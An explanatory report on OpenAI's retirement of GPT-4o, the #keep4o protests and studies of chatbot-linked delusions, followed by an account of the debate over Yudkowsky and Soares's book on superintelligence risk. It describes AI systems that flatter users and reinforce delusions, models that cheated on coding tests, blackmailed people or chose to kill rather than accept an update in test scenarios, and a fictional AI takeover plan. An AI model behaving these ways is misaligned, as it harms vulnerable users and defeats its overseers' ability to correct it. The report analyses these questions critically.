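OpenAI retired GPT-4o and several other ChatGPT models on 7 August without a transition period, and old conversations reopened in GPT-5. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quoted a Reddit user who didn't need a better coding model and relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay". On 8 August, Altman wrote on Reddit that he would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could select it again, and he promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Free users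 did not get it back.

On 11 August Altman discussed the outcry in a post on X, which Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* quotes. He wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, and that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models they used in their work. He also wrote that if a user was mentally fragile and prone to delusion, "we do not want the AI to reinforce that". He thought it was clear what to do in such extreme cases, and worried more about people who feel better after each conversation while ChatGPT gradually leads them away from their long-term well-being. He was also "uneasy" at the prospect of many people trusting ChatGPT with their most important decisions.

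Altman's subtler case is hard to act on because the users it describes are satisfied. OpenAI began with the clearer case. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that OpenAI would soon send some sensitive chats, such as those showing acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected".

Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that some of its answers had changed. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on X on 27 September that OpenAI was testing the switch. He wrote, in a statement copied by Willison (2025), that it applied to "sensitive and emotional topics", one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder observed that this was broader than the acute distress OpenAI had first mentioned. One user quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious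 ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* called the model menu "basically UI theater". OpenAI had a reasonable case for switching models in a crisis, but it could have shown the switch on screen without waiting for users to ask.

### Who joined #keep4o

Users campaigned against the removal under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag, made by 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". About 13% described practical dependence, such as a creative business built around the model. Some posts expressed both, and more than half fitted none of Lai's categories.

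Lai also examined why private disappointment became a protest. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were about 1.85 times as likely as other posts to use language about users' rights, such as demands for consent or a say in OpenAI's decisions (27.7% versus 14.9%). The 95% confidence interval for this ratio is 1.28 to 2.68, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but its size is uncertain. Lai found no clear link between mentioning a loss of choice and using language about grief and betrayal.

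Overlap between the categories may account for part of the result. Lai searched for separate sets of phrases, but someone who complains that OpenAI took away a choice is close to claiming a right to choose.

Of the 31 posts with the most forceful wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 (51.6%) used rights language. Because the sample is so small, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 68%, and a single account may have written several of the posts. The share also did not rise steadily as the wording became more forceful. It was 14.6% in the 41 posts that described the loss of choice explicitly but less forcefully, no higher than in the posts that barely mentioned it. Lai treats the jump among the most forceful posts as only suggestive.

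Wu followed the campaign for longer, collecting 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. Six of those eight months fall after September, so the study mostly covers the period after the first outcry. A language model sorted the posts. Of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or emotional continuity, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights, with some posts counted under two headings. Very few posts were mainly about finding a replacement.

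The accounts in Wu's collection averaged almost ten original posts each, which suggests a committed group. Neither study can show how many of ChatGPT's other users cared.

### The case for GPT-4o and the case against it

Defenders of GPT-4o could point to people who said it had helped them through anxiety and depression. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reported that one such account on Reddit received 10,000 upvotes. An adult without delusions who has found such help has good reason to object when a company removes it overnight. Casey Fiesler, a professor quoted by Willison, agreed that ChatGPT should be more careful with personal advice, but pointed out that taking it away without warning could hurt people who already relied on it.

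Critics thought the warmth that users valued was itself the danger. *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), by the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a co-author, grants that chatbots' habit of validating people makes them excellent at supporting those under everyday stress. But it argues that this habit also makes them "tragically incompetent at providing reality testing" for people with severe mental illness. If this is right, users' gratitude is poor evidence that a chatbot is safe, because someone whose delusion it supports may also feel understood. In November the OpenAI employee Roon wrote on X that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it "dies soon". Campaigners could fairly read the post, which he later deleted, as contempt for something they valued.

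Frances and his co-author admitted that their evidence was anecdotal, and sceptics argued that anecdotes were inevitable with so many users. If two in every 10,000 people have a first psychotic episode in a given year, 140,000 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users would have one, even if it had no effect on anyone. Many would mention ChatGPT in their delusions, much as earlier patients believed that their televisions were sending them messages, and journalists could easily find striking cases. This is a sound objection to inferring a cause from timing, but it does not show that chatbots are harmless, because an increase in illness could go unnoticed among so many cases.

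### What the data can settle

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. Raicu's *About chatbot psychosis* noted that Altman had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. With that many users, the percentages would correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

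Many of those people may have been well, since OpenAI warned that its detection produces false positives. If one user in 10,000 had such symptoms and the software wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,000, it would flag about ten healthy people for each sick one. OpenAI also didn't compare its users with similar people who did not use ChatGPT, so the estimate cannot distinguish people whom ChatGPT made worse from people who were already ill when they wrote to it. The estimate does show that even a small effect could matter a great deal.

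Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at an American medical centre. They found 28 people, or 0.013%, whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them and had caused new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, a far higher share than among psychotic patients who had used AI for ordinary purposes. These findings fit Sakata's description of AI as a "trigger" better than the idea that ChatGPT drives healthy people mad, and suggest that people in the early stages of an illness are especially vulnerable.

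The true number is probably higher, since doctors do not always ask about chatbots or write down the answer. Factors other than the model could help explain why doctors recorded 24 of the 28 cases after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. More than half of the period searched came after the release, and over the same years ChatGPT gained users and doctors heard more about the problem. Bergson and colleagues say their design cannot establish causation.

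*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested users' complaint that newer models had lost their empathy by giving GPT-4o and two newer OpenAI models the same scripted messages in 14 emotionally difficult scenarios. Average empathy scores were almost identical, between 8.73 and 8.83 out of 10. The newest model, GPT-5-mini, was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis, scoring 9.20 against 8.41, but gave somewhat less cautious advice. In a scenario where a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis recognition score fell to 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8.

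This is useful evidence that a warm model can miss danger, but it does not prove that users imagined the change. An AI judge gave the scores, nobody had checked them against clinicians' ratings, and the first author founded the company that makes the scoring tool. GPT-5-mini was also not the main model that replaced GPT-4o. All the empathy scores were near the top of the scale, so the test could easily have missed a difference in tone that mattered to someone who talked to GPT-4o every day. The test also cannot settle the argument over psychosis, because none of its scenarios was about delusions.

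OpenAI's October figures are more direct evidence on that argument. Clinicians who compared answers in difficult mental health conversations found 39% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. But on a separate automated test of hard cases, OpenAI scored the updated model at 92% and the August version of GPT-5 at 27%. So the model that first replaced GPT-4o still had serious weaknesses in these conversations. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test built from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, found that current chatbots still show behaviours typical of such conversations.

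### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Two weeks was more warning than users had received in August, but it is doubtful that it was the "plenty of notice" Altman had promised. The company said that it had used their feedback to improve the personality of its newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates demand, because free users had not been able to choose GPT-4o since August. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were in revolt again, partly over the newer model's colder personality. Wu's count of #keep4o posts peaked around the day of the retirement.

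This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Some campaigners have since changed their demand, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). In October 2026 one of them asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that people could run the model without OpenAI.

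## What did "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" argue, and how did people on X answer it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treated Grok's "MechaHitler" posts, ChatGPT's flattery and "AI psychosis" as early signs of a much greater danger. Their book about that danger, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out on 16 September 2025, and people on X shortened the title to IABIED. Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for almost two decades, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies them. Soares is MIRI's president.

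The "It" in the title is a superintelligence. The authors predict that everyone will die if anyone builds one "using anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*. They do not predict when that will happen, and they think people can still choose not to build it.

### The argument and its assumptions

The authors' argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Companies grow AI systems rather than design them. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, but they cannot read those numbers to find out why it behaves as it does.
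2. Training does not reliably produce the goals its makers want. It strengthens whatever drives lead to good results in training, and those drives can lead somewhere else once the AI has more options. The authors' main analogy is evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes. It gave them a taste for sweet food and sex, and their descendants invented sucralose and contraception.
3. A superintelligence with other goals would defeat humanity. It would not need to hate anyone, because pursuing almost any goal on a vast scale could kill people as a side effect, for example by using up the oxygen or giving off too much heat. In the story that fills the middle of the book, an AI named Sable releases a seemingly mild virus that causes cancers, so that people turn to it for cures.
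4. Engineers get only one try. They can test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and the methods must then work the first time on an AI that could.
5. So nobody should build a superintelligence, and governments should halt the work by international agreement.

Kelsey Piper, who has argued with Yudkowsky for years, reviewed the book in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* and separated its arguments from its assumptions. She found that it argues at length that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, that it would almost surely want something that destroyed humanity as a side effect, and that all existing plans to prevent this would fail. Piper agreed that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, and compared plans to contain it to a five-year-old's plan to trap a parent in a bedroom. The book left her as uncertain as before about whether engineers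 could give a superintelligence safe goals.

Piper thought two other claims recurred throughout the book with hardly any argument. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that simply answers questions honestly, without long-term goals of its own. The other is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. She thought most of the intelligent disagreement was about long-term goals, because many people expect companies to build something like a much better ChatGPT. Companies already sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, which makes the first claim more plausible. But an agent can pursue a user's goal until the task is finished without having any goal that lasts longer.

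### What people wrote on X

Zvi Mowshowitz, who admired the book, collected responses in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies* and *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Many came from people who had followed Yudkowsky for years, so the responses show what experts and enthusiasts were arguing about rather than what most X users thought.

Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, defended the authors. He wrote that expecting to keep control of a superintelligence with anything like today's understanding was at least as wild as expecting to lose it. He allowed that they might be overconfident, but denied that their view was extreme. Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist, asked whether a more extreme view was even technically possible. Oliver Habryka replied that plenty of people want to ban AI tools already in use, whereas the authors only want to stop superintelligence.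 Both had a point, because Bach was talking about the book's prediction and Habryka about the policy it calls for.

The journalist Matthew Yglesias doubted that superintelligence was imminent but agreed that releasing one "with current levels of understanding would be a profoundly dangerous act". His doubt about timing does not affect the book's argument, which is about what happens if someone succeeds. He also did not find a 0% chance of survival credible, and that objection does challenge the argument. According to TheZvi, commenters pointed out that the authors put the chance at roughly 0.5% to 2%. That corrects the figure, but it hardly answers someone who thinks the four premises are each too uncertain to justify a 98% chance of extinction.

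Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, disagreed with Yudkowsky "quite strongly" but warned that anyone who thought him *obviously* wrong should not be building AI. Shear disputed the assumption that a superintelligence must have a fixed goal. He agreed that giving it one would be like setting off a bomb, and wanted to build a system whose goals were stable but could change.

Yudkowsky answered that engineers would then have to specify how the goals may change. If they got that rule wrong, the AI would resist correction just as it would with a wrong goal. If the changes followed no consistent rule, the AI would foresee its future self working against what it wants now, and would rewrite itself to prevent that. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who experiments with language models, replied that recent evidence made it more plausible that an AI could acquire good goals without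 anyone formally specifying them. Janus had no explanation for this and called it "grace". Yudkowsky's reply is a serious problem for Shear's proposal as it stands, but it is less effective against Janus, who was appealing to how models behave.

The philosopher William MacAskill rejected the argument itself. He objected to the book's comparison of AI training with evolution because evolution had no foresight, while developers can test a model in many deliberately difficult situations, adjust it directly and partly inspect its workings. He also disputed the premise that engineers get only one try, since they could use each generation of AI to help align a slightly stronger one. Rob Bensinger, in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compared this reasoning to giving a general one new soldier a day and concluding that he can never stage a coup. Testing the general's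 loyalty while he is weak may not show what he will do once he has enough soldiers to win.

The comparison shows only that such tests could mislead. MacAskill replied that Bensinger had not shown why AI-assisted work was bound to fall short. He put the chance of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, and wanted to try many measures at once, including ways to slow AI self-improvement.

Zach Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism and sits on a trust that oversees Anthropic, objected to the authors' strategy of demanding a halt and to the certainty behind it. He complained in a thread on X that they presented doom as a foregone conclusion, leaving no room for AI's benefits and drawing attention away from dangers such as mass surveillance. Mowshowitz replied that a prediction about what happens *if* someone builds a superintelligence is not a foregone conclusion, and that people can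 worry about surveillance too. Robinson also weakened his own case by citing estimates of 0.4% to 3% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, then granting that most people would not accept a 3% chance of losing the people they love.

Other complaints were only about the writing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, found the argument hard to reach through "so many parables". Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *Book Review*, called the prose "unbearably smug and self-satisfied". David Manheim, who liked the style, wished critics would say whether they disagreed with the thesis, and doubted that 90% of the people discussing the book on X had read much of it. Aella, another defender, imagined scientists responding to a warning about an approaching asteroid by complaining that the book wasn't very good and the asteroid was 20% slower.

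### Would a superintelligence win?

In longer reviews, critics tested the book's premises one by one. Lawfare called the thesis unproven because it depended on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

Gary Marcus, a critic of language models who had called GPT-5 overhyped, focused on whether the AI would win. He agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that governments should worry more. But he thought the book's story depended on too many unlikely events, such as an AI building a biological weapon and the authorities failing to notice. If a plan needs five independent steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the plan has only about a 3% chance of success.

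TheZvi answered that Sable does not depend on a single chain of events, because it tries different approaches and keeps backup plans. If an AI had ten independent plans, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be about 40%. Real attempts would not be independent, since one failure might alert people and lead them to shut the AI down. The calculation therefore doesn't give the real odds, but it shows that an outcome can be likely even when any one detailed story of how it happens is improbable. Marcus's conclusion, that victory is possible but not inevitable, would still be a strong reason not to build such an AI.

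### The charge that nothing could prove the theory wrong

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made the strongest case against the book, whose methods they called closer to theology than science. They had a stake in whether the book was right, because they founded Mechanize, an AI company that critics say will destroy the world through its work.

Barnett and colleagues argued that if current training methods produce alien goals, researchers should be able to find signs of them in current models. The book's chapter on how training produces such goals contains a dialogue between two aliens and a story about an invented company, but almost no research. Yudkowsky and Soares put most of their evidence online, including Grok's antisemitism, ChatGPT's sycophancy, users' delusions, and models that cheated at programming or blackmailed people in tests. Barnett and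 colleagues replied that these failings are rare, and human rather than alien, as Hitler's antisemitism was.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a chatbot's friendliness is little evidence of its goals, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues objected that this makes the theory unfalsifiable, since by the same reasoning a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. They added that Yudkowsky and Soares had not predicted today's language models or how easily companies would make them friendly, and had then declared both compatible with their theory.

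They also rejected the comparison with evolution. Natural selection acts only on genes, which don't contain what a person learns. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts every number in the network directly, so they thought training was more like raising a child. A child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

In a line-by-line reply on LessWrong, S.K. pointed to GPT-4o's preoccupation with spirals, which is hard to describe as a human drive. S.K. also argued that human drives in an AI would not be reassuring, because giving it good values might then be no easier than preventing a nation from embracing Nazism. A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum observed that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous enough. These replies are sound because the book's conclusion depends on a superintelligence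 having goals that conflict with human survival, not on those goals being strange.

S.K.'s answer to another objection is less satisfying. Barnett and colleagues had asked why nobody catches AIs plotting to kill everyone, and S.K. replied that no current model would gain anything by trying to kill everyone, because none could survive without people. That is plausible, but Barnett and colleagues were complaining that the theory predicts nothing visible until it is too late, and S.K.'s answer implies the same.

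Part of the theory can be tested, though. If companies learned to train models that no user could provoke into breaking their rules, that would cast doubt on the premise that training fails to produce what developers intend. No one can safely test the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone. That justifies caution about building one, but it is not evidence for the claim.

### Do engineers get only one try?

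Barnett and colleagues thought engineers could make AI safe the way they had made cars and aeroplanes safe, by releasing versions, finding faults and correcting them. They compared future AIs to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which cannot take over the world. They argued that while AIs had this intermediate level of power, people could watch what went wrong and adjust.

Clara Collier made a similar objection in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*. She wrote that most researchers are much less convinced than MIRI that a single AI will rapidly become able to defeat all of humanity. Even some who expect AI to seek power foresee several competing systems that grow stronger over years, which would give people many chances to catch them. Mowshowitz replied that the book's argument does not require a sudden leap, and that its story does not include one.

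In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms granted that people might learn something useful from a weaker AI's failed attempt to take over. But he defined "it" as an AI that would succeed, and people would not get a second chance after building that. Collier thought gradual progress would give them more than one chance. Both can be right, because engineers may have thousands of chances to learn from weaker AIs and still get only one chance with the first AI that can win. The value of those earlier lessons depends on how closely the last weak AI resembles the first strong one. It may not resemble it closely if it behaves well partly because it detects that it is being tested, or that it could not win.

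Events have partly supported the critics on this point. Ladish, who had defended the authors, wrote that Yudkowsky once expected AI to pass very quickly from the level of a "village idiot" to that of Einstein, and that this had turned out "quite wrong". Slower progress might let people use AIs for safety research before those AIs become strongly superhuman.

### What a chatbot's misbehaviour can show

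The authors compare chatbots with superintelligence most carefully in their online supplement, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* ChatGPT can explain that encouraging a person's delusions is harmful, yet it has encouraged them in long conversations. The authors conclude that an AI can know what its makers would want without acting on it. They admit that the model might merely lose track of what it knows, and they warn against confidently assuming that lessons from language models will carry over to superintelligence.

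Evidence supports a theory over its rivals only if that theory makes the evidence more likely than they do. Companies train chatbots to be polite, so nearly everyone expects politeness, and it barely favours either side. To that extent, Yudkowsky and Soares are right to give good behaviour little weight. Grok's "MechaHitler" posts would be surprising if it were easy to make AI reliably nice, so they count against that view. They are unsurprising if alignment is difficult but engineers can correct faults as they appear, which is close to what Barnett and colleagues believe. The posts therefore give no reason to prefer Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction of extinction to this more hopeful view.

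The "MechaHitler" posts are also poor evidence about lasting goals. According to xAI, Grok's behaviour depended on three lines of instructions. The AI in the book is dangerous because it keeps pursuing its goals when people try to change them, and nothing in the episode suggests that Grok had such goals. Laboratory tests come closer to showing them. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies describes a hypothetical scenario, constructed by Anthropic, in which nine out of ten models "showed (or at least acted out)" a willingness to kill a person rather than accept an update. The qualification in brackets matters because a model playing a part in a story could produce the same answers as one that had survival as a goal.

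Present failures also don't show whether the problem gets easier or harder as AI improves. OpenAI's October update of GPT-5 handled difficult mental health conversations far better than the August version, so companies can correct a fault once they know about it. But people learned of the delusions because users and their families could describe what had happened, and an AI capable of deceiving its makers might not leave such evidence.

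### Sales and the demand for a halt

*IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* reported that the book reached seventh place on the New York Times bestseller list for combined print and electronic nonfiction, and eighth for hardcover nonfiction. TheZvi reported that it was also eighth in nonfiction on Apple Books and second in Britain. The New Yorker and The Guardian later included it among their best books of 2025, according to the publisher's description on Apple Books.

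These rankings are evidence that the book reached many people but not that it persuaded them, since many buyers may have agreed already and others may have remained unconvinced. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, endorsed the book, though he remained sceptical that the current path of AI development would lead to extinction.

Yudkowsky and Soares offered governments *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, but cautioned that they are not experts in international law. MIRI's *Summary* of a proposed agreement describes fifteen articles, partly modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries would monitor training runs above 10²² arithmetic operations and prohibit those above 10²⁴, or above 10²³ for further training of an existing model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial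 Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) argue that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.
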